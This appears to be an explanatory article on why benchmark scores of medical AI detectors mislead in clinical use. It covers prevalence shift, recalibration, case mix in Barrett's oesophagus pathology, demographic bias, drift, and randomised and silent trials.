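Suppose two clinics each use the same detector, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent, on 1,000 patients. Half the patients have the disease in the first clinic, and 2 per cent have it in the second.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 450 of 500 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 of 500 | 98 of 980 |
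| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 90% | 16% |

The positive predictive value, in the last row, falls from 90 to 16 per cent even though the detector makes errors at the same rate in both clinics, because the second clinic has far more healthy patients who can get a false positive. Of the 884 negative results in the second clinic, 882 are correct, mainly because so few patients there have the disease.

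Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic sees. Barrett's oesophagus, for example, is a change in the lining of the gullet that sometimes leads to cancer, usually after a stage of abnormal growth called dysplasia, which pathologists grade as low or high. According to the medical education outlet ReachMD, researchers tested grading software on 232 slides without dysplasia, 117 with low-grade dysplasia and 140 with high-grade dysplasia. Its specificity for high-grade dysplasia was 94.8 per cent, or about 18 false alarms among the 349 other slides. At most 89 per cent of its high-grade calls were therefore right, assuming it caught all 140 high-grade slides. In a clinic where 2 per cent of slides show high-grade dysplasia, the same specificity would produce about 51 false alarms per 1,000 slides, and at most 28 per cent of the high-grade calls would be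 right.

### The same AUROC and a different threshold

A change in disease frequency leaves the expected AUROC alone, but it can move the best threshold a long way.

Suppose a hospital considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the model's probabilities are correct, the hospital should flag every patient with a probability above 10 per cent, because at 10 per cent the expected harms of a missed cancer and a false alarm are equal. But if half the patients in the training data had cancer and only 2 per cent of the hospital's patients do, the true odds of cancer for any given scan are 49 times lower than the model's predicted odds. A true probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, then corresponds to predicted odds of 49 to 9, or a predicted probability of 84 per cent. The hospital should therefore raise its threshold from 10 to 84 per cent, but it could not learn this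 from the AUROC.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of changing class frequencies on 30 medical image tasks, including endoscopy, X-ray and MRI. They compared balanced test sets with others in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration got worse as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best. F1 scores changed by as much as 0.46.

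Godau and colleagues' remedy needs no labelled images from the new clinic, only an estimate of how common each disease is there. The developer reweights the old data to match those frequencies and then refits the scale and offset of the model's raw scores. This kept the calibration error close to zero and reduced wrong decisions by 25 per cent on average, compared with no correction. Few researchers seem to recalibrate. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly mentioned it.

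Correcting a model's probabilities for a new setting assumes that diseased and healthy cases look the same there as in the old data. A new organ or scanner will often break that assumption, and a correction fitted on the old data may then do little good. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of a benchmark for pneumonia in children, adjusted each model's confidence on validation data and checked it on the official test set. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it grew in 9 of 26 runs.

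A model that refers uncertain cases to a doctor can become less useful on new data because it refers too many. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) describes such a model. Its developers set one version to classify about half the images itself. When they applied it unchanged to 614 images from another dataset, only 20.5 per cent passed its confidence check. Doctors would have had to review the other four-fifths, even though the AUROC of 0.787 might be considered acceptable. A more permissive setting advised against a needle biopsy for only six images. None of the six showed cancer, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 39 per cent.

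### The hard grade in Barrett's oesophagus

A model's score also depends on case mix, the range of conditions and severities among the patients. Two clinics with the same share of diseased patients can differ in how hard those patients are to diagnose. A test that contained only healthy tissue and advanced cancer would be easy, and would leave out the cases for which pathologists most want help.

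*Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett's esophagus pathology* (Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 pathology foundation models on a much more realistic set of cases. The 3,528 slides came from 790 patients in BarrettNet, a German study that recruited at 21 centres. Each model stayed frozen, and a classifier trained on its embeddings sorted slides into four classes. The table shows the results for the average of the five models that agreed best with the experts.

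| Class | Slides | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tissue | 1,455 (41%) | 80% |
| Barrett's without dysplasia | 1,697 (48%) | 84% |
| Barrett's with dysplasia | 145 (4%) | 52% |
| Cancer | 231 (7%) | 63% |

The combined model had an AUROC of 0.907 and classified 80 per cent of all slides correctly, but it recognised only about half of the dysplastic slides. Dysplasia prompts doctors to shorten the time between check-ups or begin treatment. Maier (2026), reading from the paper's charts in *Nineteen Foundation Models and Barrett's Esophagus*, reports that the model called about a quarter of the dysplastic slides non-dysplastic, which could mean too long a wait before the next endoscopy, and about a fifth cancer.

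Suppose a referral centre receives mostly difficult cases, with 10 per cent normal slides, 40 per cent non-dysplastic, 40 per cent dysplastic and 10 per cent cancer. If the model classified the same share of each class correctly as before, its accuracy would drop from 80 to 69 per cent, even if the slides within each class looked exactly the same as in BarrettNet.

On the simpler task of deciding whether a slide showed cancer, the combined model was 95.9 per cent accurate, but calling every slide cancer-free would have been 93.5 per cent accurate. The model found 73 per cent of the cancer slides, and about two thirds of its cancer calls were right.

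The AUROC would also have been a poor guide to choosing a model for dysplasia. Virchow had the highest AUROC of any single model, at 0.901. CONCH had an AUROC of 0.891 but recognised 63 per cent of the dysplastic slides, more than the average of the five best models. Each test split had roughly 15 dysplastic slides, so CONCH's result may be partly luck. Some of the errors may also come from the labels, because expert pathologists often disagree about dysplasia.

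Kazemi and colleagues describe their work as a retrospective benchmark and call for external validation. The 21 centres supplied varied patients, but one institute in Munich processed all the biopsies and scanned them with a single type of scanner. It also preserved the tissue with a fixative other than the formalin that most laboratories use.

### Worse for some patients than for others

An average over all patients can hide a group in which the model does badly. *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* (Caruso, Harvard Medical School news, December 2025) describes a test of four pathology models on slides of 20 cancer types. Accuracy differed by patients' self-reported race, gender or age in about 29 per cent of the diagnostic tasks. For instance, the models were worse at distinguishing types of lung cancer when the patient was male or African American, and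 types of breast cancer when the patient was younger. The 29 per cent figure does not measure how large the gaps were.

Researchers led by Kun-Hsing Yu found three likely causes of the gaps in diagnostic performance between patient groups. The training data included fewer slides from some groups. Some cancers are also more common in certain groups, and the models became better at diagnosing those cancers in those groups. The models may also have used signs of particular mutations to identify a cancer type, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rarer. The team then used a method called FAIR-Path to train the models to give more weight to differences between cancers and less to differences between patient groups, which reduced the gaps by about 88 per cent.

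Yu attributes the gaps to models that pick up demographic information from the slides and rely on it. The claim that models can pick up this information is well supported. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, trained models to predict patients' sex, age group and self-reported race from 1.3 million slides of 25 organs, all from one New York health system. The average AUROC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. But Chen and colleagues warn that neither these results nor a gap in accuracy proves that a diagnostic model uses the information.

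The results varied widely by organ. The AUROC for predicting sex was 0.97 on stomach tissue and 0.59 on the pancreas, and for race it was 0.79 on skin and 0.53 on the pancreas. If a developer held out the pancreas and found no gap between patient groups, that would be weak evidence that there is no gap on skin or stomach slides, where a model has much more demographic information to misuse.

A model that is fair at one hospital may also be less fair at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from five other collections. They judged fairness by how much more often a model missed disease in one patient group than in another. Models with a better AUROC in Boston usually had a better AUROC elsewhere too. But in five of 16 combinations of finding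 and patient group, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly called ill patients healthy about equally often in women and men. When the same model was used on X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model whose embeddings held the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one that was fairest at the original site. They also found that making models fairer sometimes made their calibration more uneven between groups, so a hospital may have to decide which matters more. FAIR-Path's 88 per cent may well shrink at a hospital whose slides were not part of the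 study.

### What changes once the model is in use

A held-out test takes place once, and hospitals keep changing afterwards. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists changes in scanners, patient populations, disease frequencies, coding systems and working routines among the causes of drift, a gradual change in a model's performance. A detector that passed a test on kidney slides in January can make more errors in June because the laboratory has switched to a different stain.

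Researchers also often exclude damaged or blurred slides before running the model, as Dippel and colleagues did with Munich slides that had conspicuous tears. Suppose a detector has a published sensitivity of 95 per cent, measured only on good slides, but rejects one slide in ten. If rejected slides are as likely as others to show cancer and nobody follows them up, the detector finds only 85.5 per cent of all the cancers.

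A detector is less useful if staff ignore its warnings. In the second clinic above, five out of six warnings are false, and staff who notice this may start to dismiss them. If they dismissed a third of the correct warnings from a detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent, they would heed warnings for only 60 per cent of the diseased patients.

Trusting a model too much is hard to spot. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that close agreement between users and a model may reflect either good judgement or overreliance. If a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the pathologist agrees with it in 95, the pathologist must have accepted at least five of its ten errors. The hospital needs the correct answers to find this out, because the agreement rate alone looks like a success.

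When doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes later used to judge it. Suppose software flags patients with Barrett's oesophagus who have a high risk of cancer, and doctors remove the abnormal tissue. Many of those patients will never get cancer. Anyone who compared the software's predictions with the outcomes would count its most useful warnings, the ones that led doctors to prevent a cancer, as false alarms.

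### Trials with real patients

Because of these effects, the best evidence of benefit comes from comparing care with and without the software, ideally with patients assigned at random. Few devices have such evidence. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a search for trials of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5 per cent of the devices to registered prospective trials, and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. The search may have missed some trials, but hardly enough to change the conclusion that such evidence is rare.

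*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reviewed 86 trials, many of them in gastroenterology and radiology, and found that 81 per cent reported a positive result on their main measure. This probably overstates how well clinical AI works overall, since teams tend to run trials of promising tools and journals favour positive results.

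The largest trial in medical imaging so far is MASAI, a Swedish study of breast screening. Hernström and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest score.

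With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The share of women with a false alarm was nearly the same, at 1.5 per cent with the software and 1.4 per cent without it. A higher detection rate can include slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result supports the conclusion that reading with the software was no worse.

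No test on stored images could have produced these figures, because they depend on how radiologists responded to the scores and on which examinations got a second reader. They also come from one screening programme. A clinic where one tired radiologist used the same software without a second reader could get quite different results.

### Silent trials, local validation and monitoring

Randomised trials are expensive, and no hospital can run one for every product it considers. *AI as an intervention* recommends running a silent trial before a randomised one. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, but nobody involved in their care sees its output.

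*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial at an English hospital trust of software that finds abnormalities on chest X-rays. Radiologists worked as usual, and researchers reviewed the software's results afterwards. The trust then used the findings to choose settings and prepare the safety case that the National Health Service (NHS) requires. Because the software's results did not affect care during the trial, errors posed no risk to patients, but the trial also could not show whether radiologists would have trusted the software too much.

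A hospital can also begin with local validation on stored cases with known diagnoses, which is quicker. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models' specificity fell by up to 24 per cent on data from elsewhere, and it calls local testing essential before clinical use. The table compares the options.

| Method | What it can detect | What it leaves out | Main cost |
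|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation on stored cases | Lower accuracy with the hospital's own scanners, stains and patients | Number of warnings in daily work; doctors' reactions | Experts' time to select and check cases |
| Silent trial | Real case mix, rejected images, number of warnings, gaps between groups of patients | Doctors' reactions; effect on patients | Connecting the software, then waiting for enough cases and diagnoses |
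| Monitoring during use | Changes after the start, such as a new scanner | Slow losses and rare errors, unless someone keeps checking diagnoses | Permanent staff time |
| Randomised trial | Effect on care and on patients' health | Later changes; rare diseases | By far the most money and time |

The work needed to test the model at a hospital depends mainly on how many diseased patients the test must include. With 100 of them, a sensitivity of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If 2 per cent of slides show the disease, the hospital has to run the model on 5,000 consecutive slides to find them. A pathologist would need 250 hours to reread all of those slides at three minutes each. Using the diagnoses from the routine reports takes almost no extra work, but any mistakes in them can make the model's measured accuracy too high or too low.

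The hospital could instead measure sensitivity and specificity on 100 diseased and 100 healthy slides from its archive, which a pathologist could check in 10 hours. To work out how many warnings would be right, the hospital would then have to use the real frequency of the disease rather than the sample's 50%.

Confirming a diagnosis can also take a long time. A pathologist's report on a biopsy is usually ready within days, but a suspicious chest X-ray may need a CT scan, a biopsy or months of follow-up, and MASAI needed about two years of follow-up to count interval cancers. Patients whom nobody suspects of having the disease often never get a definitive test. In the second clinic, 18 of the 20 diseased patients were among the 116 with a warning. If the clinic investigates only those 116, it will never learn about the other two, and the detector will seem to have caught every case. Checking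 a random 100 of the 884 patients without a warning would have only about a one in five chance of finding at least one of the two.

Monitoring has the same difficulty, because a count of warnings can miss a loss of sensitivity. The count is easy to keep and will expose a sudden change, such as a jump from 116 to 180 warnings per 1,000 patients in the week a new scanner arrives. But if sensitivity drops from 90 to 70 per cent, the detector flags only four fewer diseased patients per 1,000, and the count varies by about 10 through chance alone. With correct diagnoses for all 20 diseased patients, the hospital would see that the detector caught 14 instead of 18. A detector that still had 90 per cent sensitivity would catch 14 or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time. A hospital that wants to notice such a loss therefore has to keep paying for diagnoses.

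Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials or monitor AI models. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how researchers run them. That review, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, notes that this stage has received less attention than either model development or formal clinical studies. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, many reviews recommend monitoring but do not specify which measures to use, how often to check or when to act. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor their models or withdraw them from use.

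McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also see the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap, and argue for silent trials to fill it. Because silent trials lack common standards, their methods deserve close reading. They are still worth running, since even a simple one tests the model on the patients who will depend on it.

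### Diseases too rare for a local trial

There is a good reason to test on held-out organs despite these limits: for the rarest tumours, a test on similar tissue may be the only evidence developers ever get. A hospital that sees a tumour type twice a year would need 50 years to collect 100 cases for a silent trial. Fifty such hospitals could together collect them in one year, but two cases per hospital would provide almost no evidence of how the model works at any one of them.

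That is a reason to run the test and take a failure seriously, but it doesn't make a pass stronger evidence. A hospital can combine the test with a silent trial on common tissue. The trial checks the scanner, the stain and the local mix of patients, while the held-out organ gives some idea of how the model performs on unfamiliar biology. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* similarly recommends that, before doctors start to use a system, its developers run it silently and document how it handles unusual inputs, such as anatomy unlike any in its training data. The combination can still miss problems that arise only when the new organ and the local stain occur together.

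Even a good detector is less useful when a tumour is rare. If 1 patient in 1,000 has the tumour and the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, fewer than 1 in 100 positive results will be correct, so testing everybody would make little sense. The detector could be more useful for patients whom a pathologist already suspects of having the tumour. If 30 per cent of them have it, 79 per cent of positive results would be correct, provided that the detector worked as well on them as on everyone else. It may not, because even the patients without the tumour in this group have tissue that looked suspicious to a pathologist.
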